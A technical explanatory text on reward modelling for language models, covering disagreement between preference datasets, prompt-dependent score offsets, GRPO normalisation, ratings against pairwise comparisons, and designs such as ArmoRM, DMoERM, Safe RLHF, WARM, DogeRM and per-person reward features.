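Real preference datasets do disagree. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven of them, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two responses in each pair and had a language model describe the features the autoencoder found. To compare datasets, they had another language model judge which response showed a given feature more, in 10,000 pairs per dataset. They then estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

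Some preferences held throughout. People liked direct answers and structured formatting nearly everywhere. Others changed direction:

| Feature | Preferred in | Disliked in |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, LMArena | Anthropic's data |
| An informal tone | LMArena | PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing an unsafe request | Anthropic's data | LMArena |

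LMArena collects votes from people who compare chatbots online, PRISM contains many conversations about contested topics such as abortion, and annotators for Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values. On LMArena, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

Movva and colleagues warn that mixing such datasets may cancel out preferences or affect language models in unexpected ways, but they didn't test this by training a reward model on a mixture. Touvron and colleagues saw no negative transfer when they added forum votes to the data for Llama 2. This may be because Reddit posts look quite unlike questions to a chatbot, so a reward model could learn to score jokes highly in replies to the posts but not in answers to the questions.

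An opposite sign also doesn't prove that people would disagree about the same two responses. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The team inspected the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model trained on such data could learn to penalise the subject even on prompts where it is relevant.

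The Reddit votes come from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset that covers many of the site's communities. To test whether communities conflict as datasets do, researchers could train one reward model on votes from a single community and another on the same number of votes from many. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

When two datasets conflict and the developer knows which standard to follow, relabelling is better than averaging. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed.

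Relabelling can't resolve a disagreement between legitimate preferences. The most divisive feature in Community Alignment was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Paragraphs lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer them. Giving each annotator a personal weight on this feature improved predictions slightly. Without such a weight, a pooled reward model will tend to favour lists for everyone, because a question seldom shows which format its author likes.

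## Comparing scores between different prompts

Nearly all the preference pairs described so far compare two responses to the same prompt. They show which of two answers about leaves is better and which of two answers about tax is better, but not whether the leaf answers are better than the tax answers. A reward model still scores all four on one scale, and some developers use those scores to compare answers to different prompts.

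### What same-prompt pairs leave open

Suppose a reward model gives the two leaf answers 5 and 4, and the two tax answers 1 and −1. The gaps are 1 and 2, the losses are 0.31 and 0.13, and both leaf answers score higher than both tax answers. If we subtract 4 from both leaf scores, they become 1 and 0, and the better leaf answer only ties with the better tax answer. If we subtract 7 instead, both leaf answers score lower than both tax answers. We can't distinguish these three models using same-prompt pairs, however many we collect, because adding any prompt offset c(x) to the scores leaves every gap, and therefore every loss, unchanged.

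Something other than the labels has to determine the offsets. When only the final layer trains, a feature with the same value for both responses, such as prompt length, cancels out of every update, so its weight stays at its random starting value.

Suppose training has raised the weight on answer quality to 1, while the weight on prompt length is still at its starting value of 0.3. The leaf prompt has length 1 and its best answer has quality 3. The tax prompt has length 5 and its best answer has quality 2. The scores are 3.3 and 3.5, so the tax answer scores higher. With the same training data and loss but a starting weight of −0.3, the scores would be 2.7 and 0.5, and the leaf answer would score higher.

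The labels matter indirectly, because they produced the weight of 1 on answer quality. If the network measures quality on the same scale for the leaves and tax prompts, that weight also gives sensible comparisons between them. Whether the scale is the same depends on the architecture and pretraining.

The choice of base model affects even the rankings within a prompt, which the labels constrain. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models. Replacing the usual Llama 3 base with the best model of similar size improved results on RewardBench by 3% to 14%. They didn't measure the offsets between prompts, which no labels push toward the same values in different models.

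### Which uses depend on the offset

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) sorts the uses of a reward model by whether prompt offsets affect them. The last row is an addition to the paper's list.

| Use of the scores | Effect of prompt offsets |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt | None |
| Comparing two language models' average scores on the same prompts | None |
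| Keeping the top-scoring 30% of a dataset with many prompts | Changes which responses stay |
| Accepting every response above one threshold | Changes which responses pass |
| Reinforcement learning without a per-prompt baseline | Adds noise |

Meta's 0.15 safety threshold for Llama 2 applied to every prompt, so it relied on safety scores being comparable between prompts.

In reinforcement learning, the offset harms training less directly, by making the updates noisier. The algorithm samples a response and changes its log-probability in proportion to the reward minus a baseline. Suppose a language model writes each leaf answer half the time, a single logit controls the choice, and there is no baseline. With scores of 5 and 4, the logit's update is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 after the better answer and −0.5 × 4 = −2 after the worse one, an average of 0.25. With scores of 1 and 0, the updates are 0.5 and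 0, which also average 0.25. The offset doesn't change the average update, but it makes the standard deviation nine times as large, so the algorithm needs 81 times as many samples to estimate the average equally well.

### Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its spread

A baseline that depends on the prompt removes this noise. Some algorithms train a second network to predict the average reward from the prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, instead samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each reward with

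$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation. Any prompt offset raises r_i and r̄ equally, so it cancels. A baseline of 4.5 in the leaf example makes both updates exactly 0.25. Subtracting the average over a whole batch of different prompts wouldn't have this effect, because each prompt would keep its own offset relative to the others.

Dividing by s also removes the scale of the differences. If one prompt's responses score 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1, and another's score −1, −1, 3 and 3, both groups become −1, −1, 1 and 1. A gap of 0.1 means the higher-scoring response is predicted to be preferred only 52% of the time, compared with 98% for a gap of 4, yet both groups affect the language model's training equally strongly. A group of responses with nearly identical scores can therefore add a lot of noise.

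Unlike the offset, the size of a gap comes from the labels, so the division discards information. It can still be worthwhile with a pooled model, because labellers who nearly always agree on one task produce large gaps there. That task would otherwise dominate training, even if its differences matter no more to users than those on other tasks. Dividing also corrects errors of scale, such as the slight under-confidence of models trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data.

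Subtracting each prompt's mean score does no harm in reinforcement learning, because only responses to the same prompt need to be compared. It is a problem for filtering a dataset, because the answers to one prompt may all be bad and the answers to another all good, and subtracting the means hides that difference.

### Selecting responses from many prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much subtracting the mean hurts performance in that setting. Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. They took 378 prompts with four responses each, scored all 1,512 responses with a reward model and kept the highest-scoring 454 (30%). A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and the best possible selection 3.73.

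They then repeated the selection with centred scores. For each prompt, two small language models wrote twelve reference responses, and the team subtracted the references' average score from the scores of the four rated responses. Centring can't change the order of responses to one prompt, so it affects only how many responses each prompt contributes to the selection.

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating kept, raw scores | Change after centring |
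|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 |

Removing the offsets made the selection worse for all six models, and for two Claude models that gave numerical ratings. If the offsets were arbitrary, removing them should have helped. The offsets of the three models trained on pairs were useful even though the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain them, probably because the networks measure some parts of quality similarly on different prompts. The models trained on ratings selected slightly better responses, but two of the three were trained on HelpSteer ratings.

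The result mostly held on other tasks. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow precise instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered coverage of the source's key facts for five of the six models.

Raw scores were still far from ideal. If someone who knew the human ratings decided how many responses to keep from each prompt, and the reward model's scores were used to choose which ones, the selection would fall only 0.04 to 0.06 short of the best possible average. Raw scores fell short by a further 0.36 to 0.48, so most of the error was in comparing prompts. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable because no real method has the ratings in advance.

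It is also unclear how much training benefits from better data selection. The team fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on data chosen by raw scores and, separately, on data chosen by centred scores, and the results were indistinguishable. Neither version clearly beat the untuned model, so the test was probably too weak to show a difference.

### Where the offsets come from

HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two responses per prompt, allows a closer look at the offsets. On its 519 validation prompts, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings, but for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried three substitutions to find out why.

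The prompt-only condition paired every prompt with the same polite reply, which only promised to help. If the prompt alone determined the offset, this reply's score would correlate closely with the average score of the real responses to each prompt. The correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 across models, so the prompt alone explains only a small part of the offset, and the sign of the correlation differs between models.

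The generic-prompt condition kept the real responses but replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Differences between the original prompts still accounted for 44% to 59% of the variation in scores. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and often a style, so a model can give them similar scores without seeing the prompt. On HelpSteer, however, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

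In the transplanted-prompt condition, they scored each response under four random prompts from the same dataset. Scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, and a response scored highest under its own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is compatible with Mao and colleagues' finding that swapping the prompt barely changed another model's reward gaps, because a wrong prompt makes both responses irrelevant, and if both scores fall by the same amount, the gap stays the same. A model's scores can therefore depend strongly on the prompt even when the prompt-free part of the gap determines which response scores higher.

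Some offsets are plainly mistakes. Among single-turn prompts, all the released models in this comparison scored responses to the longer prompts 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations lower than responses to the shorter ones, although annotators rated the two groups about equally.

The same threshold can also keep different shares of different datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. The average rating of the responses kept was about the same on both datasets (roughly 3.2 to 3.4), so the amount of data varied more than its quality. A developer who needs a fixed amount of data would have to reset the threshold for each dataset.

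### Asking people to compare answers to different prompts

A label that ranks an answer to the leaf prompt above an answer to the tax prompt does constrain the offset, because c(x₁) − c(x₂) no longer cancels from the loss. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that such comparisons also produce more accurate labels.

Let ξ(Δ) be the probability that an annotator picks the better of two responses whose true rewards differ by Δ. The theorem states that

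$$\mathbb{E}\,\xi\big(|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)|\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\xi\big(|r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)|\big)$$

where the left side averages over pairs that share a prompt and the right side over pairs from two random prompts. The main reason is that some prompts get better answers than others on average, which makes the differences between responses larger and easier to judge.

For example, suppose rewards vary around each prompt's average with a standard deviation of 1, the averages also have a standard deviation of 1, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. The annotators would then label 73% of same-prompt pairs and 78% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

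The proof assumes that the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and that this distribution has the same shape for every prompt, though its centre and width can differ. It also assumes that ξ rises with Δ, but more slowly as Δ grows. Some human evidence suggests that larger differences are easier to judge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated same-prompt comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

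The assumption that ξ is the same function for both kinds of comparison is more doubtful. People may find it unnatural to say whether an explanation of red leaves is better than advice on a tax return, since the two answers serve different needs. In the example above, the whole advantage disappears if annotators become 29% less sensitive to a given difference when the prompts differ. More accurate labels also aren't always more informative, because when one answer is clearly better, the label gives little information about how much better it is.

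Sun and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, using responses from six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained reward models on 40,000 pairs of responses, either to the same prompt or to different prompts, then used the reward models to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs generally chose better responses, even though the test only compared responses to the same prompt.

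Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. When the team generated ten responses to every prompt and used only the two in the middle of the ranking, same-prompt training often failed to improve on the language model's ordinary responses, and adding cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When the team used the best and worst of the ten, cross-prompt pairs made little difference. Randomly chosen responses were nearly as similar in quality as the middle two, so cross-prompt pairs may help with ordinary data. More varied responses to the same prompt might help just as much.

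However, an existing reward model supplied all the labels, with added noise, and was also used to evaluate the results. Its scores are as easy to compare across prompts as within one, so the experiments can't test whether people find cross-prompt comparisons harder. If it was trained on same-prompt pairs, as most reward models are, its training labels didn't constrain its own per-prompt offsets either.

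In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), human annotators agreed on 68% of comparisons between answers to different instructions and 67.5% of comparisons between answers to the same instruction. In one example, they preferred an answer to a question about a pet's health over a confused refusal to give a chilli recipe. Each had lost to another answer to its own instruction, so the cross-prompt label added information that the same-prompt labels lacked.

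So the comparisons were not too unnatural for people to agree on. But if responses to different prompts really differ more than responses to the same prompt, and people judge both kinds of pair equally well, agreement should have risen noticeably. The extra difficulty of comparing across prompts may have cancelled the benefit, or the differences may not have been larger in this data. People can also agree for a shallow reason, such as preferring any answer to a refusal. Nobody seems to have compared a reward model trained on human same-prompt labels with one trained on an equal number of human cross-prompt labels.

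### Ratings against comparisons

Absolute ratings can also fix the offset. If e is a response's score minus its rating, and ē is the average of e over the n responses to one prompt, the usual squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 \;+\; \bar e^{\,2}$$

A prompt offset leaves the first part unchanged but changes the second, which is smallest when the average score matches the average rating.

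Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to isolate the value of the prompt averages. They trained small Qwen models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each, using the correct averages, averages shuffled between prompts, or only the first part of the loss. They then selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs:

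| Prompt averages in training | Average rating kept | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% |

The model trained without averages was the most accurate within prompts but selected the worst responses. A developer who chose between these models by held-out accuracy would pick the wrong one for filtering. The correct averages helped by a similar amount in a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

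In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss selected responses rated 0.18 points lower than those selected by a model trained on full ratings. Only a third of that difference can be attributed to the prompt averages, because training on ratings with those averages removed still beat Bradley–Terry by 0.12 points. The rest may be because ratings also show how much better one response is than another, or because the two kinds of training used different settings.

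The drawback of ratings, as Ziegler and colleagues found, is that people use scales differently. Suppose a lenient rater gives the leaf answers 4 and 3, and a strict rater gives equally good tax answers 3 and 2. Both raters get the gap between their two answers right, but the model learns an offset of 1 between the prompts that reflects only who did the rating. If developers assign raters at random, these errors mostly average out over many prompts. But if programmers rate the code and more lenient people rate the chat, the model learns to score code answers lower, and more data collected the same way won't correct this.

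Subtracting each rater's average score removes differences in strictness, but it also removes any real difference in quality between the kinds of prompt that different raters saw. Bao and colleagues instead turned each scientist's ratings into pairs, which cancels out that scientist's strictness. Having several people rate each response reduces the error but costs more. Having each of them rate every kind of prompt guards against mistaking a rater's strictness for a difference between kinds of prompt.

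Ratings on a numerical scale aren't necessarily absolute. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 both use a scale from 0 to 4, but differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer and almost none in HelpSteer2. The cause is uncertain because the responses, raters and procedures all differed. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to each prompt in sequence, and may have used the scale partly to mark which was better.

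## Designs between one pooled model and many separate ones

HelpSteer's annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can train one network to predict all five ratings, then decide for each prompt how much each rating should count. Several other designs also share some weights between tasks and keep the rest separate.

### Separate scores, weighted by the prompt

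If φ_k(x,y) scores one quality of a response and g_k(x) is the weight that the prompt calls for, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose there are only two scores, for helpfulness and harmlessness. Response A does what the user asked and scores (2, −1). Response B declines and scores (−1, 2).

| Prompt | Weights | Reward of A | Reward of B |
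|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Dangerous | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.4 | 1.4 |

If the weight on helpfulness is g, A leads by 6g − 3, so the ranking flips at g = 0.5. Small errors in the weights don't change the ranking here, but a large one can reverse it. If a user asks for malware and the model weights the scores as it would for any coding prompt (g = 0.9), A leads by 2.4. The model then predicts a 92% preference for the wrong response, although neither quality score is wrong.

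ArmoRM, the model with 19 quality scores, works this way. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference pairs, then fitted 19 linear outputs to ratings from eight datasets. Most datasets rate only some of the qualities, so the loss skips the missing ratings. Because the model is frozen, each output is a separate regression on the same hidden representation, and a developer could add a twentieth without changing the other 19.

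ArmoRM scores similar qualities from different datasets separately. It has two helpfulness scores because about 200 people in the US rated helpfulness for HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated it for UltraFeedback under different instructions. Separate scores avoid averaging two standards into one, at least until the scores have to be combined.

A small gating network takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which the scoring pass already computes, and outputs the 19 weights used to combine the scores. Wang and colleagues trained it on one GPU with the Bradley–Terry loss, using about a million pairs. The network has roughly 6 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the whole model.

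Since every φ_k is an inner product w_k · h, the reward is also

$$r(x,y)=\Big(\sum_k g_k(x)\,w_k\Big)\cdot h(x,y)$$

so each prompt in effect gets its own final layer. Nadaf warns that treating any single direction as ArmoRM's reward direction would be misleading for this reason. Aggregate analyses in the reward-lens library use the plain average of the 19 directions, which leaves the gate out.

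On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, compared with 83.6 for the reward model whose network it reuses. The largest gains were on reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and Chat Hard (65.1 to 76.8), while ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The frozen network evidently contained useful features that its original final layer had weighted badly. It is harder to tell how much the gate contributed, because ArmoRM also used new ratings, new pairs and a correction for length, and the comparison doesn't include a version of it that uses the same weights on every prompt.

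### Do the scores measure what their names say?

Because ArmoRM's scores are named, a developer who sees a high reward can check whether it came from honesty or from verbosity. But Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores were highly correlated with the verbosity score. The gate's weights are never negative, so it can't correct for this by subtracting verbosity. Wang and colleagues instead subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score before the gate combined them, choosing each multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. A score can have zero correlation with verbosity over a whole dataset and still favor longer responses on some prompts and shorter ones on others.

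RewardBench tests only the combined reward, so a good result there doesn't show that the honesty score measures honesty. The combined reward could do well even with mislabeled scores if the gate learns when each one predicts the winner. Ordinary preference pairs are also a poor test, because the better response is often more correct, clearer and safer, so a score for any of those qualities would rank it first. A proper test needs pairs that differ in one quality and match on the rest. On those pairs, the score named for that quality should predict the winner better than the other scores do.

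### Experts and adapters

A developer can separate the tasks further by giving each its own sub-network, or expert, and sending each prompt to one of them. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) describes such a reward model for a mostly Chinese dataset of role play, small talk, text creation and two kinds of factual or opinion questions. A small router identifies the task for each prompt.

Quan separated them because of a preliminary test on three of the tasks. Models trained on one task were right on 56.7% of role-play pairs, 54.3% of small-talk pairs and 58.1% of text-creation pairs. One model trained on the data from all three got 52.0%, 51.5% and 54.8%. The main results do not show this apparent negative transfer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data was right on 58.2% of pairs, and the ordinary models' scores on individual categories, which appear to come from training on one category at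 a time, average 58.3% when weighted by category size.

Within each task, DMoERM has five or six more experts, each for one quality such as empathy or logic. These are adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a network that otherwise stays fixed. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with

$$W + UV$$

where U is tall and thin and V is short and wide. If W is 2,048 by 2,048 it has 4.2 million entries, but with a rank of 32, Quan's setting, U and V together have only 131,000. A language model supplied the labels for each quality. A final small network combines the adapters' hidden vectors into one reward and learns how to do so from the human preferences.

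The table shows accuracy for reward models with 1.8 billion parameters and for GPT-4 as a judge. The last column covers prompts outside the five tasks, such as maths, code and translation.

| Method | All pairs | Outside the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 58.2% | 54.4% |
| Mean score of five ordinary reward models | 62.4% | 56.6% |
| Quality adapters, no routing by task | 67.0% | 61.3% |
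| DMoERM | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4, no example | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4, one example | 62.3% | 61.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the quality adapters, which needed extra labels. To check whether the extra labels alone explained the improvement, Quan trained the version without routing on a sixth of the data, so that it used as many labels in total as the ordinary model. This version still reached 64.1%.

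Routing by task added 3.7 points. Part of that gain may come from the lists of qualities, since DMoERM has a list for each task and the version without routing uses one list for all of them. The gain was also 3.7 points at 7 billion parameters, and 3.6 at 14 billion. If routing helped by removing interference, and larger networks have less interference, the gain should have shrunk as the models got larger. Either the interference persisted at 14 billion parameters or the task-specific lists accounted for most of the gain.

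Training DMoERM's experts for a single task took about 80 GPU-hours, around eight times as long as training an ordinary reward model of the same size. DMoERM also has to store five full networks. Only one runs for a given prompt, but it has to run once per adapter, because the adapters change the hidden states from the early layers on.

A design with fewer weights would keep one frozen network for all tasks and give each task one adapter. With Quan's settings, an adapter for a 24-layer network of 1.8 billion weights has about 6 million weights, or 0.35% of the total. Retraining one task's adapter can't affect another task. The tasks would share only what the frozen network had already learned, so the choice of data for its initial training would matter a great deal.

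### Reward and cost models

Safe RLHF, like Llama 2, keeps separate models for helpfulness and safety and combines them only during reinforcement learning. According to Quan, the team behind it had found that one reward model trained on both kinds of data did worse on each. The second model outputs a cost C, which is higher for more harmful responses. Training maximises the average reward R while keeping the average cost below a limit, which in practice means rewarding each response with

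$$R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)$$

and raising λ whenever the average cost is over the limit. In the example with A and B, let the cost be the harmless score with its sign reversed. The totals are 2 − λ for A and −1 + 2λ for B, so B wins once λ is above 1.

Safe RLHF applies the same λ to every prompt, so a coding prompt with these scores would also get the refusal. ArmoRM's gate can give safety less weight on an ordinary coding prompt, but Safe RLHF relies on the cost model to give both answers nearly the same cost, so that λ makes little difference.

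A limit on average cost also requires costs to mean the same thing on every prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't ensure this, because adding a constant to all of that prompt's costs leaves the comparisons unchanged. Labeling each response as safe or unsafe can, because the labels fix the zero point of the cost scale.

### Averaging the weights of several models

Running two or more reward models for every score multiplies the compute needed. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the models' weights and runs the result as a single model. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model, but fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network stay close enough that interpolating between two models' weights gave an accuracy at least as high as interpolating between their accuracies.

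WARM averages the weights of reward models trained on the same preference pairs but with different data orders, learning rates and similar settings, so it addresses noise and memorisation, not conflict between tasks. Its advantage over averaging the models' scores comes from the network having several layers. Suppose there are ten runs, and a feature depends on an early weight that computes it and a later weight that uses it. Both weights are 1 in the runs that learned the feature and 0 in the others. If all ten runs learned it, the averaged weights are still 1 and 1. If only one did, they are 0.1 and 0.1, and their product is 0.01, whereas averaging the ten scores would leave the feature at 0.1. Weight averaging therefore keeps the features that every run learned and removes most of what a single run memorised about a mislabelled pair.

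On Reddit summaries, a language model trained with a WARM reward beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same kind of language-model labeller that produced the training preferences, so the figure measures agreement with that labeller.

Averaging reward models for opposed tasks would be a mistake. If two models share h and differ only in their final layer, averaging their weights is the same as using weights of (0.5, 0.5) on every prompt. A and B then both score 0.5, so the merged model can't rank one above the other on either the coding prompt or the dangerous one.

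Merging suits skills that the reward model lacks. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, took a general 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model and blended in a language model that others had fine-tuned on maths:

$$\theta = 0.35\,\theta_{\text{maths}} + 0.65\,\theta_{\text{reward}}$$

The final scoring layer came unchanged from the reward model. The middle row of the table shows the results of training the reward model further on a small set of maths pairs instead. The first four columns cover parts of RewardBench. For the last column, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each school maths problem and the reward model picked one.

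| Reward model | Maths | Code | Chat Hard | Safety | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 35.3% |
| Trained on a few maths pairs | 68.7% | 79.1% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 35.2% |
| Merged with the maths model | 85.2% | 84.1% | 44.7% | 43.8% | 40.5% |

The maths model was never trained on preference pairs. The existing final layer could still use its features because both networks had started from the same pretrained weights. But the gain in choosing real solutions was much smaller than the gain on RewardBench, and the Chat Hard score fell by about 3 points.

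Lin and colleagues also merged maths and code models into the reward model at the same time, which kept all of the maths gain and most of the code gain. They haven't tried less related subjects such as medicine and law. Choosing the proportions requires a small validation set, because accuracy falls if the specialised model gets too much weight.

### Weights for each person

When people disagree and nothing in the prompt shows whose standard applies, a gate has nothing to go on. The model needs to know who is asking. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person h a list of weights:

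$$r_h(x,y)=w_h\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

During training, the network learns the features φ from everyone's comparisons and a separate w_h for each rater. For this, the dataset only has to identify who made each choice. For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only w_h, which is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best answer.

The team tested this with simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model didn't have access to these properties, so it had to learn its own features from about 61,000 comparisons. It then predicted the choices of 500 new simulated people. With ten comparisons from each, a version with 32 features was right about 70% of the time. Thirty comparisons were enough to adapt well, and further comparisons helped only slightly.

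Barreto and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They trained an ordinary pooled reward model, then refitted its final layer to each new person using the same ten comparisons. This did no better than the pooled model without refitting, probably because the pooled model lacked the features on which people differ. If half the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, the average preference is zero, so a feature that counts adverbs is no use in ordinary training, and refitting the final layer can't add it later. A developer who expects to personalise a reward model therefore has to separate the raters from the start.

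For a fixed number of training comparisons, the team's theory favours many raters over many comparisons from each. With m raters who make n comparisons each, the uncertainty in the measured loss depends on

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)$$

where the two variances describe how much the loss varies within one person's choices and between people. More comparisons per rater shrink only the first term. This is the same trade-off as between prompts and comparisons per prompt, and the formula is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater. A single comparison says very little about a rater's own weights, however, so that extreme would probably be a bad way to learn personal features.

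Real people may be harder to fit than the simulated users, whose tastes were exactly linear and free of noise. A second test used existing reward models in place of users, with 50 comparisons for each new user. The personalised model matched or clearly beat the pooled one in most cases. The reward models' preferences are closer to human ones than the simulated tastes were, but each model reflects an average over many people.

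Personal weights also stay the same from prompt to prompt. Someone who wants short answers about code and long ones about history gets one compromise weight on length, unless the network has learned a feature that combines length with subject. If the developer retrains φ, the stored weights w_h no longer match the features, so each person's weights must be fitted again.

### Writing the criteria before judging

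All these designs fix the list of scores, tasks or features in advance. A generative reward model can avoid this by writing criteria for each prompt. If it is asked to judge two explanations of a tax form, it might write that a good answer names the right form, gives the deadline and uses no jargon. It then checks each response against these criteria and gives a verdict. In terms of the first formula, the model produces both the φ_k and the g_k in words. A developer can change the standard by editing the instructions, without further training.

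Some evidence suggests that stating criteria first helps people. Quan gave annotators 200 pairs of written texts. For half of the pairs, they chose the better text directly, and for the other half, they first judged five qualities, such as logic and readability. When they judged the qualities first, agreement on the overall choice was 5 percentage points higher, and the work took only about 10% longer.

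In Quan's table, GPT-4, prompted without an example, beat the ordinary reward model by 5.7 points on prompts outside the five known tasks and by at most 4.3 points on any of those tasks. The general judge's advantage was thus greatest where the trained model had the least relevant data. DMoERM still did better than GPT-4 on the prompts outside those tasks, despite being far smaller. On RewardBench, GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.2 as a judge and ArmoRM scored 89.0.

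These figures probably understate what a generative reward model can do, because GPT-4 is an old model and these judges weren't trained for the task. But a large model doesn't necessarily perform well, as the large general model's result on RMGAP showed.

Written criteria also require someone who can state them. Barreto and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices made by a simulated person and asked them to predict the next one. Neither did better than chance. A preference for fewer adverbs is hard to guess from ten examples, though it is easy to fit with a weight. Real users often can't explain their preferences either.

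The main drawback is the extra computation. Suppose a prompt and response total 800 tokens. A scalar model processes them in one pass. A generative model of the same size that writes 600 tokens of criteria and critique processes 1,400, and it is much slower because it has to produce the 600 one after another. Averaging eight sampled judgments to reduce noise raises the total to 5,600 tokens, seven times the scalar model's. For a reinforcement learning run with two million responses, as in the 2019 experiments, even one judgment per response would mean writing 1.2 billion tokens.

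### Comparing the costs

The designs differ most clearly in memory use when there are many tasks. An 8-billion-parameter network takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Twenty separate models need 320 gigabytes, while one network with twenty adapters, each 0.35% of its size, needs about 17.

The table measures the compute per score in passes through a network of the same size. The data column excludes the data needed to train the shared network. Every design except fully separate models can spread that requirement over all its tasks, with the error rates given earlier for shared features.

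| Design | Data for one more task | Memory | Cost per score | Prompt that fits no known task | Updating one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | Pairs to add to the pool | One network | One pass | Shared features apply as far as they can | Retraining can shift every task |
| Separate models with a router | A full set of pairs | One network per task | One pass | Router has to pick an unsuitable model | Other models stay the same |
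| Prompt-weighted scores (ArmoRM) | Ratings for a new score, pairs for the gate | One network plus under 0.1% | One pass | Gate may choose poor weights | Other scores stay the same, but the gate needs retraining |
| Experts with quality adapters (DMoERM) | Pairs, plus labels for each quality | One network per task, plus adapters | Five or six passes | Router has to pick an unsuitable expert | Other experts stay the same |
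| One adapter per task | Pairs for a small adapter | One network plus about 0.35% per task | One pass | Developer can switch the adapters off | Other adapters stay the same |
| Reward and cost models (Safe RLHF) | A full set of pairs for each standard | Two networks | Two passes | Both models score it | Other model stays the same, but λ has to adjust |
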